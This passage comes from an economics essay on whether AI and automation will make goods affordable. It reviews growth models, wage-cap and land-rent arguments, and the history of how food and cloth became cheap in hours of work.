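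Their other evidence is the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers. In American private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3%, even though computers became vastly more powerful and spread into far more kinds of work. The price of computing power fell faster than firms increased their use of it, as the model predicts when σ is below one. Moving more tasks to computers should have pushed the share up, so the fall is good evidence that σ is below one, though it does not show how far below. The data also end before the large spending on AI data centres of 2025 and 2026.

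Both kinds of evidence are about the technologies of the past few decades. They are a reasonable guide if AI makes existing tasks cheaper, but a weaker one if AI gives people new ways to do without the expensive tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. In the model, firms do each task with either a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so a firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same and saves nothing at first. If machines then improve 3.6% a year faster than workers, after 20 years the machine does the task for about half the worker's cost, or less if wages rise relative to the cost of machines.

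To measure this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines were doing in each decade, which official statistics don't record. They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes a report on them. For the car industry, they first asked it to list 100 essential tasks, such as assembling engines and fitting tyres, that a person could in principle do and that carmakers did both in 1950 and today. They then asked how far the industry had automated each task at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017, and averaged the answers.

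They applied the same method to agriculture, computers, retail, software and private business as a whole. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing. The rate was around 4% in the computer industry.

The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, but bad at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects.

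They report these results in Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026:

- Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did at the same tasks. The gap was 3.6 points in private business as a whole and 9.5 points in the computer industry.
- Workers' own improvement at the tasks they kept, together with all other sources of TFP growth, contributed almost nothing in private business. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950.
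- If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

The last result is the best historical support for the weak-link argument. If machines had only improved at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks would soon have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks. This suggests that extending AI to work it cannot yet do matters more than improving it at what it already does well.

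The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half of what Deep Research estimated, the gap between machines and workers in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The value of σ matters less here, because at least 57% of TFP growth would still have disappeared at σ = 0.1. The method was also rough in places. In the instructions printed for the car industry, the question is still about the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task.

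In Version 0.3, dated 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. They put the gap between machines and workers at 5 points or more and said that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two gave in February, says that automation accounts for around half of past growth. Version 0.5 followed in May. The broad finding that growth needed machines to spread to new tasks has changed less than any of the percentages.

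### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the future. They add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop speeds up growth, while the remaining weak links slow it down.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth. They try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, and eventually falls to about 0.5%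 a year if people keep 3% of tasks.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means only that the equations break down, because the model includes workers and machines but no land, energy or raw materials. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate, so it is deliberately extreme. With the newer numbers in Jones's slides of 1 May, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

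If pay keeps up with output per person, the average time price halves in roughly 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and roughly 7 years at 10%. Altman's pace of one halving every two years would require growth of about 41% a year. Neither simulation comes close to that in the next decade.

Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he says growth could explode, but slowly. Other economists expect less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's reply, which estimates 0.7 points.

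### Replies to the weak-link argument

In his 2025 post, Coey accepts Baumol's reasoning but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. His example has two products, houses and computer code, and only code becomes cheaper to produce. Growth eventually falls to zero because the price of code collapses and code becomes a tiny part of spending. This would be nothing like a recession today, because people could still be far richer than before. Cheap lighting made people richer in the same way, and economic statistics mostly missed it.

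How much richer people get again depends on σ. In the simplest version of Coey's example, people want houses and code in fixed proportions, so σ is zero and they can end up with at most twice as much of each, the same limit as for shirts and haircuts. If σ were 0.5 and people still started out spending half their money on each, free code would make them four times as well off. Coey is therefore right that cost disease allows very large gains, but only if people are fairly willing to replace houses with code, or if most of their spending goes on things that become cheap.

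Coey argues that σ itself can change, because inventors have a strong incentive to find substitutes for whatever stays expensive. Baumol's standard example of slow-improving work was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as ever. Recordings now let anyone hear a quartet for almost nothing, and Baumol acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. A substitute can also remove the need for the work, as when a drug prevents an illness that would have required weeks of nursing. The argument is weaker where people want a human to do the work, as many parents do for the care of a young child.

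Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds directly to Jones and Tonetti, using numbers from an earlier version of their paper. One of his objections is that their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real firms would aim research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. This is a fair criticism of the equations, but firms had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical data already include whatever they achieved. The objection matters most if AI makes research on the hard tasks more productive than it used to be. Coey thinks this is plausible and suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

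Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour. The number of human workers grows slowly, but firms could add digital workers as fast as they could pay for the computers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, software can already replace people completely at a task, so the main change would be speed, because digital workers could take over many kinds of work at once. They would remove the weak links in office work much faster than past automation did, but would not do physical work such as repairing roofs. Coey adds that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it treats all ideas as alike. He concedes that suggesting changes to a model is far easier than building a better one.

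The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks σ will soon stop mattering. In the model, output rises slowly because people, who improve slowly, must do the remaining tasks. Once machines can do those tasks, a low σ no longer ties growth to human work. The timing depends on when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects around the end of this decade. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

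Bayesian Investor is right that the historical data may miss a recent change. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, before AI could do much paid work. He also cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing longer and longer computer tasks, but he offers less evidence that the trend extends to physical work. He says that robot software mostly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Even if he is right about 2030, factories would still have to build the robots, and the forecasts in Asterisk and from RethinkX allow 10 to 20 years for that.

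If robots took over all human work, the economy could grow only as fast as factories could build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of factories could double in about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post that uses American data on what each industry buys from the others, gives a similar figure. An economy could grow that fast only if it concentrated on the industries it needs to copy itself, and few households want to buy those industries' products.

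Economists who study the question disagree in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better benchmark scores alone may therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

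Fast growth would also not make everything affordable. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He concedes that something might prevent AI from taking over dementia care, but says that such work is not necessary for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". Families would still have to pay for that care, however. If the economy doubled every year and carers' pay rose as fast as everyone else's, a family would still have to work about as many hours as it does now to pay for an hour of a carer's time.

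## The case that goods can get cheap while many people can buy less

Cheaper goods make people better off only if their incomes don't fall as fast as prices. Affordability is price divided by income, and the falling-wages view is that AI may lower both.

Suppose a week's food costs $100 and a worker earns $20 an hour, so the food takes 5 hours of work to buy. AI and robots then cut its price to $50. If pay stays at $20, the food takes 2.5 hours. If pay falls by two thirds, to $6.67, the food takes 7.5 hours, half as long again as before. In general,

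new time price ÷ old time price = (1 − fall in price) ÷ (1 − fall in wage)

which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.333, or 1.5. Things become harder to afford whenever pay falls by a larger proportion than prices.

The supply-chain example shows how this could happen. When machines and buildings counted as purchased inputs, a $100 product contained $75 of labour and $25 of land, energy and other costs. If robots do all the work at a third of the cost, the labour cost falls to $25 and the product's price to $50. A worker who has to match the robots' price loses two thirds of her pay, but the product's price falls by only half, because the other $25 has not changed. A worker whose job robots can't do still earns $20 and gets food at half price.

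### Pay capped by the cost of a machine

An employer will not pay a person much more than a machine costs to do the same job equally well. The $100,000 robot from the abundance argument costs about $4.60 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision, so if it matched a labourer, it would cap the labourer's pay a little above that.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this means for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model,

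highest possible wage = (computing power needed to replace the worker) × (value of a unit of computing power)

If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could earn 2 cents elsewhere, the bookkeeper's pay is capped at $20 an hour. The cap stays above zero because computing power always has other uses. But in the long run the value of a unit becomes constant, so pay stops rising while output keeps growing with the number of computers, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

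That limit may be far away. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, replacing all eight billion people would take at least 8,000 times the capacity of the world's computers.

Restrepo expects AI to take over every task that growth depends on, but perhaps not hospitality, crafts or live performance. The cap would still apply to pay in those jobs, because firms would automate them if pay rose above it.

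### The race between automation and investment

Pay could collapse well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the building of machines. Automating a task raises output, which raises pay, but it also crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Pay falls to what a machine earns for the same work once

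share of tasks that machines can do ≥ K ÷ (K + L)

where *K* is the amount of work the existing machines can do and *L* the amount people can do. Beyond that point, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everybody, and some people have to compete with machines directly.

In one of their illustrations, machines can do ten times as much work as people, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2. Pay rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, back to where it began, by the time they can do 91%, even though output is then eleven times what it was with no automation. Rising wages during the early stages of automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

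Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths over time:

| What machines can do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|
| Take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Rises with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Every task within 20 years | Grows slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Many tasks quickly, while a long tail of tasks stays human | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 as investment catches up |

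These paths illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Two changes to the model move pay in opposite directions. If 10% of income goes to a fixed resource such as land or minerals, pay peaks after about 10 years even on the first path, and falls to the machine level after 25. If machines also do research, technology can improve so fast that pay rises along with output. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely, but leave modeling them together to others.

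Matthew Barnett puts most weight on the fixed resource in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In his formula, the wage is proportional to

A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where *A* is technology, *L* is human and AI workers together, *K* is machines and buildings, and *W* is land. If workers and machines both double while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of 2^(−c). With *c* at 0.1, that is a fall of about 7%, which a 7% improvement in technology would cancel.

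By this arithmetic, scarce land would cut wages substantially only after enormous growth. Without technical progress, ten doublings would halve the wage, and lowering it from $20 an hour to $1 would take 43. Wages would fall faster if other inputs were harder to substitute for land than this formula assumes, or if AI workers multiplied before factories and railways did, since each worker would then have less equipment. Barnett thinks technical progress could keep wages up for many years but must eventually slow down.

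In a pre-industrial economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers who could not feed themselves died and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI workers need only energy, so this lower limit on wages would disappear. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He did not derive these odds from the formula.

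### What comparative advantage protects

Barnett argues that comparative advantage, a common reply to this case, guarantees people something useful to do but not a living wage. People have a comparative advantage in the work at which they are least far behind machines. Suppose a machine is 100 times as fast as a person at writing contracts but only twice as fast at cutting hair. The machine should write contracts and the person should cut hair, since each hour of the person's work frees half an hour of the machine's. If a machine hour is worth $100, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If machines become so plentiful that a machine hour is worth $1, the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

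Restrepo has a better argument for optimism. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them into it would raise total output. So total wages cannot fall below their level before AI, even though the wage for each skill has a cap.

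The argument holds only if nothing except labour and computing power is scarce. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid the AI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand supplies of land and energy. So he and Barnett disagree mostly about how scarce land and energy will become. The same condition applies to the $100 product, whose price could have fallen as far as the worker's pay if the last $25 had not included land and energy.

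Some people's wages can fall even when total wages rise. In Restrepo's model, pay for a skill drops suddenly when a new algorithm automates the last task that needed it. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a milder decline. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but pay in office-type occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster than it would without AI. Economists also disagree about the long run. In Empiricrafting, a newsletter and podcast, Seth Benzell gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, while Andrey Fradkin would not commit to an answer.

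### Demand for work done by people

When customers want a person to do the work, machines cannot cap that person's pay. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality in it. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

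Imas's main argument is that as machines make goods cheap, people become richer and buy more of what richer people like. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services. Changes in relative prices, the cause in Baumol's model, explain the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

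Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44% in value when only one copy existed, compared with 21% for AI-made prints. This supports the idea that people value a human maker, but the result may not apply to services as different from art prints as dental appointments or maths lessons.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, doubts that this demand will be large enough to keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published before Imas's essay, he argues that inventions keep giving people other things to buy. Pay in American arts, entertainment and recreation is less than 0.6% of GDP, although people are far richer than when singers were among the few entertainments for sale. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone with a superb film to watch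 may not go to a mediocre play even if it is free. Trammell concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, though wages might still rise.

Imas answers that performers are the wrong comparison. If AI does a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, and patients still want a person to explain the result, the doctor keeps a job. By his count, the relational categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That number includes many people whose customers may not care whether a person does the work. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that nobody has the data to separate them from workers whose customers do care.

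Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) points to concerts. The promoter Live Nation drew a record 159 million people to its events in 2025 and took in more than $25 billion. But that worldwide revenue equals less than 0.1% of American GDP, so live events would have to grow enormously to employ many of the people AI displaces.

Affordability also depends on who the customers are. If most income goes to the owners of machines, demand for human services depends on what those owners choose to buy, and displaced workers who crowd into service jobs push pay down. American telephone operators are a small precedent. Imas told Patel that most operators replaced by automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940 found other work, but at lower pay.

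### Where the savings go

Even a household whose pay doesn't fall may not keep what it saves on cheaper goods. Suppose every family in a city spends $250 a month less on food and clothes and would like to live closer to the centre. If no more homes will fit there, the families bid against each other until rents have risen by $250, so the savings go to landlords and nobody lives any closer.

This happens only if people spend less in total on the things that became cheap. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, turns this into an exact condition. In the model, people buy an automated good, a scarce good in fixed supply, such as land, and everything else. After paying for the automated good, they always divide the rest of their spending between the scarce good and everything else in the same ratio, β to γ. It follows that

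total rent on the scarce good = (β ÷ γ) × (M − q × X)

*M* is everything people can spend apart from income from the scarce asset, *q* is the price of the automated good, and *X* is how much of it they buy. Since *M* is fixed, rent rises only if total spending on the automated good, *q* × *X*, falls.

Suppose *M* is $100, β equals γ, and people spend $40 on the automated good, so rent is $60. Automation then cuts the good's price by 90%.

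- If people buy four times as much, they spend $16 on it, and rent rises to $84.
- If they buy ten times as much, they still spend $40, and rent does not change.
- If they buy fifteen times as much, they spend $60, and rent falls to $40.

Which case applies depends on how quickly people tire of the good. In the symmetric version of the model, rent rises if doubling the amount people have cuts the value of one more unit by more than half. Trammell uses the same test to decide whether spending will shift to human services, so landlords and carers compete for the same savings.

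Song's paper is theoretical, and all its numbers come from simulations. It discloses extensive use of AI in the derivations, code and drafting, and the proofs still need a final check by hand. The rent equation can be confirmed with a few lines of algebra. The model's assumptions are a bigger worry, because it has only one scarce good, whose supply never grows, whereas real cities can build upwards and outwards. It also assumes that competition keeps the automated good's price equal to its cost.

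Cheaper food is likely to free up money for rents, because people can eat only so much. When some other goods get cheaper, people can buy so much more of them that they save nothing. The standard example, given in Patel's interview, is coal in nineteenth-century Britain, where people spent more on coal in total because it had become cheaper to use. Patel also notes that H100 chips, which run AI models, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, because better models had given people more reasons to use them. Demand for AI was then growing fast enough to make other things scarce, including electricity and memory.

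The scarcity of chips may not last. In Song's model, a fixed stock of computers earns almost no rent once software uses each one efficiently enough, but it keeps earning rent if demand always fills the available capacity. Korinek and Suh expect chips to earn high returns for a time, then the same returns as other equipment once firms have built enough. Nobody can add land in the middle of a city, so its rent has no such reason to fall.

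### The early-industrial wage lag

Britain went through something similar when machines first spread through its factories. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) found that in the first half of the nineteenth century, real wages stagnated while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. After the middle of the century, wages rose in line with productivity. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019) quotes Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%.

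Economists dispute the size of the gap. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of national income changed little. Pay kept up with the value of what workers produced, but the prices of what they bought rose faster than the prices of what they made. According to ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, Crafts's figures show that output per worker rose by 16% and wages by 12% between 1770 and 1820.

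Both sets of figures put wage growth at 12% over half a century or more, or about 0.2% a year. They differ mainly on how much more workers produced. If Crafts is right, early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines taking income from workers, because there was little extra income to take. But several generations still saw hardly any gain in what their pay could buy, despite the famous inventions of the period.

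Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race because investment depended on profits and took decades to catch up with the new technology. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, blame rapid population growth instead. Adding millions of AI workers would have a similar effect, but could happen much faster.

The British precedent does not support every part of the falling-wages view. Wages grew slowly but did not collapse, and the pause ended. Landowners did not collect the gains either. In Allen's data, profits' share of income grew at the expense of both labour and land. People also remained essential to production, which gave wages a way to recover that full automation might remove.

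### Ownership and transfers

A fall in wages hurts people less if they have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation could push wages below subsistence while most people become much better off, because people also earn income from investments. How many would benefit depends on who holds the investments. In the United States, the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold.

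Owning land matters in the same way. If rents rise by $250, a family that owns its home loses nothing, a family that rents loses $250, and a landlord gains. In Song's model, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of spending power and their share of the scarce asset. When β equals γ, someone with 1% of the spending power and none of the land gets 0.5% of the scarce good, while someone with the same spending power and 3% of the land gets 2%.

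Governments can replace some of the lost income. The worker in the first example used to earn $800 in a 40-hour week, enough for eight baskets of food at $100 each. At $6.67 an hour she earns $267, enough for just over five baskets at $50 each. A government payment of $133 a week would let her buy eight again. The time price of a basket would still be 7.5 hours, because time prices count only wages. A legal minimum wage could keep her hourly pay up, but only if somebody still hired her at that rate.

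Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. In the interview with Patel, Imas compared several schemes. A negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, would provide an income floor as soon as it became law. Regular cheques, such as Musk's universal high income, would leave people dependent on whoever is in power. Giving everybody shares would create property that is harder to take away, but the shares would take years to pay off, and the government might choose the wrong companies. To address the risk of choosing badly, Trammell suggests raising money with a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and using it to buy shares for everyone.

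There must also be enough new income to share. If a machine costs $19 an hour and replaces someone who earns $20, the buyer saves $1 an hour, and the worker may lose many times that. Trammell thinks this situation is unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

Money alone cannot increase the supply of a scarce good. If farms can easily grow more food, the worker's $133 buys her more of it. But if every renter in a city with no room for new homes receives the same cheque, much of the money will go to landlords. In Song's model, transfers from rich to poor also need not lower the price of the scarce good, because the effect depends on how much of the extra money each group spends on it.

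## How food and cloth became cheap

Food and cloth are the best evidence that machines can make necessities cheap for people who live on wages, though wages in early industrial Britain lagged for decades. Whether care, teaching and building can also become cheap depends on what made food and cloth cheap and how long it took.

### Less labour in each bushel

In 1820, 72% of American workers worked in farming. Olmstead's chapter "Agriculture" in *Historical Statistics of the United States* lists the labour needed to grow an acre of wheat, which yielded about 20 bushels. In 1820 a farmer walked behind a plough, dragged a bundle of brush over the soil, scattered seed by hand, cut the crop with a sickle and beat out the grain with a flail. This took 50 to 60 hours. By 1890, horses pulled machines that sowed the seed and cut and bound the crop, and an acre took 8 to 10 hours. By 1930, with a tractor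 and a combine harvester, which cuts and threshes in one pass, an acre took 3 or 4 hours, and the labour needed per bushel had fallen from nearly three hours to about ten minutes.

As farmers adopted machines, farming also moved west, and some farmers found better seed and soil. Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, separated these causes by calculating how much labour a bushel would have taken if only one of them had changed. Between 1839 and 1907–11, the labour in a bushel of wheat fell from 3.17 hours to 0.76, so an hour of work produced 4.2 times as much. The later machines alone would have multiplied output per hour by 2.5, and the move west alone would have raised it by only 9%. Together they would have multiplied it by 3.8, more than their separate effects combined, because machines saved the most labour in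 the West. By 1907–11, ploughing and sowing an acre of wheat took under 5 hours there and nearly 12 in the Northeast.

Most of the gain from machines in wheat came from the reaper, which cuts the crop, and the thresher, which separates the grain. Parker and Klein left out the cost of machines and horses, so their figures measure farmers' savings in labour, which were proportionally larger than their savings in money.

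In the twentieth century, land became more productive too. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey report in the same reference work that 100 bushels of corn took 135 hours of labour in 1910–14 and 3 hours in 1982–86, a 45-fold gain. This gain combines an approximately 11-fold fall in hours per acre, from 35.2 to 3.1, with a roughly fourfold rise in yield per acre, from 26 bushels to 103. Alston and Pardey warn that the government stopped publishing these estimates in 1986 because of doubts about their accuracy, and that they seem to come from expert opinion rather than a sample of farms. The exact multiple is uncertain, but the labour saving was clearly very large.

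Plant breeding and fertiliser account for much of the rise in yields. In *Crops and Livestock*, Olmstead and Rhode attribute the growth of the corn harvest on a shrinking area of land to heavier use of fertiliser and to hybrid seed, which spread from the mid-1930s. Breeders also adapted plants to machines, for example by making a whole field ripen at once. Tractors freed land as well as labour, since about 27% of the cropland harvested in the US in 1910 grew feed for horses and mules.

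Farms also grew. The United States had more than 6 million farms in 1940 and about 2 million in 2000, on a similar amount of land, so the average farm roughly tripled in size and could spread the cost of a combine over many more bushels. Chicken farming scaled up the most. Americans raised about 34 million broilers, chickens bred for meat, in 1934 and almost 8 billion in 1998, mostly in large specialised operations. The price fell by 86% after inflation, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and chicken, which had once cost more than beef, became an everyday food.

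Farm costs fell much less than farm labour did. Alston and Pardey report that American farm output per hour of labour rose nearly 20-fold between 1910 and 1990. Output per unit of all inputs, including land, machinery, fuel and fertiliser, grew by 1.55% a year, or about 3.4-fold, because farmers had replaced workers with things they had to buy. The US Department of Agriculture's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States* shows that between 1948 and 2023, farms cut their labour by 76% but more than doubled their use of purchased materials, such as energy, chemicals and feed. Counting only the workers that robots replace will likewise overstate the savings unless the robots and their energy are nearly free.

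### Spinning, weaving and sewing

Making clothes takes three main stages of work: spinning fibre into yarn, weaving yarn into cloth, and cutting and sewing cloth into clothes. Machines transformed these stages at different times, and whichever stage was still slow limited the savings from the others.

British factories mechanised spinning first. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how the spread of factory spinning in the 1780s greatly increased demand for hand weavers to turn the new yarn into cloth. This period became known as the weavers' golden age. Then factories adopted power looms, the price of cloth fell, and hand weavers became poor or lost their work. Hand weaving was an early example of a weak link, because cheap spinning made weavers' skills more valuable until machines could weave too.

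The power loom arrived in the United States in 1814. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) estimates that output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century. By 2011, output per hour was more than 800 times its 1810 level, and the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth had fallen to roughly a thousandth of what it had been.

*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) found that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from the knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, not from inventions. A mill that bought the latest looms still had to wait for its workers to learn to run them well. Wright measured this kind of learning in twentieth-century aircraft factories.

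Sewing was harder to automate. The sewing machine, sold widely from the 1850s, made stitching much faster, but a person still had to pick up each piece of cloth, line up the edges and guide it under the needle. Machines handle stiff, uniform materials far better than cloth, which folds and stretches. Clothing companies therefore moved sewing to countries with low wages. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the magazine The Argument, describes making clothes as labour-intensive work that uses simple machinery, and says that almost every country that industrialised after Britain began with it.

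If sewing a shirt takes 20 minutes, for example, the labour costs $6 at $18 an hour and 50 cents at $1.50 an hour. Moving the sewing abroad saves the American buyer $5.50, although the shirt takes just as much work. A company can make this saving only while wages elsewhere are much lower, and once sewing has moved to the cheapest places there is little more to gain. Wages in poor countries also tend to rise as their factories succeed, which shrinks the saving. Clothes therefore became cheap partly because of machines and partly because of cheap foreign labour, and only the machines are a precedent for AI.

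### Why textile jobs rose before they fell

Although a weaver in 1900 could produce many times as much as a weaver in 1810, American textile employment grew for more than a century before it collapsed. The industry that weaves broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

Bessen's explanation starts from a simple identity:

hours of work = amount of cloth people buy ÷ cloth made per hour

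Suppose new looms double the cloth made per hour and competition halves its price. If people then buy three times as much cloth, the mills need 50% more hours of work. If people buy only one and a half times as much, the mills need 25% fewer. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

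People value some uses of cloth more than others. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys one set of clothes, and as the price falls, buys a second set, then bedding, then curtains. As long as most people can't afford most of these uses, each fall in price leads to many new purchases. Once people have nearly all the cloth they want, a lower price hardly changes how much they buy.

Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. During the nineteenth century, Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold while output per hour rose nearly 30-fold, so the total labour needed to make it more than tripled. Steel and cars followed the same pattern later, with the elasticity for cars falling from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

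Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and the model leaves out close substitutes and business cycles. It still closely reproduces employment in the three industries over many decades. Imports explain some of the job losses after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles, when actual employment falls below the model's predictions, but much less of the earlier decline.

The same elasticity determines how spending changes. Households spent more in total on cloth as its price fell while the elasticity was above one, but once it was below one, cheaper cloth left them with money for other things, which is the condition for rising rents in Song's model. Food reached this stage early, and the share of American workers in farming fell to 38% by 1900 and 2.4% by 2000. Human Progress' *It's Time to Shelf the Myths About Food Prices* puts food's share of Americans' disposable income at about 17% in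 1960 and 9.5% in 2019.

Bessen's account suggests that if many people want services such as legal advice or physiotherapy but cannot afford them, AI could create jobs by making them cheaper, as cheaper cloth did. But the account covers only cases in which machines help workers produce more. If a machine does the whole job, higher demand creates no work for people in that job. Bessen notes that machines rarely took over whole jobs in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. That record is weaker evidence now, because AI can do far more of an office job than it could when Bessen wrote.

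### A century of food in hours of work

Human Progress has published the most widely quoted record of how much work it takes to buy food, covering 42 basic foods that include flour, eggs, potatoes and several cuts of beef. According to its article *Cheaper Food Is Good News for Everyone*, Tupy and Pooley took prices that government officials collected in 1919 and looked up prices for the same quantities on Walmart's website in 2019. They then divided each price by blue-collar workers' hourly compensation that year, which was 43 cents in 1919 and $34.33 in 2019.

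The whole basket took 27.26 hours of work in 1919 and 3.85 hours in 2019, so the work that bought one basket in 1919 bought about 7.1 in 2019. Human Progress instead gives a figure of 11.73 baskets.

The difference comes from how Human Progress averages. A table from Human Progress (2024), with prices updated to 2024, lists how many times cheaper each food became in hours of work. The plain average of those 42 numbers is 9.45, the number of baskets Human Progress reports for 2024. Dividing the total hours, 27.26 by 4.45, gives 6.1. The 2019 article also uses unweighted averages, so its 11.73 was almost certainly calculated the same way.

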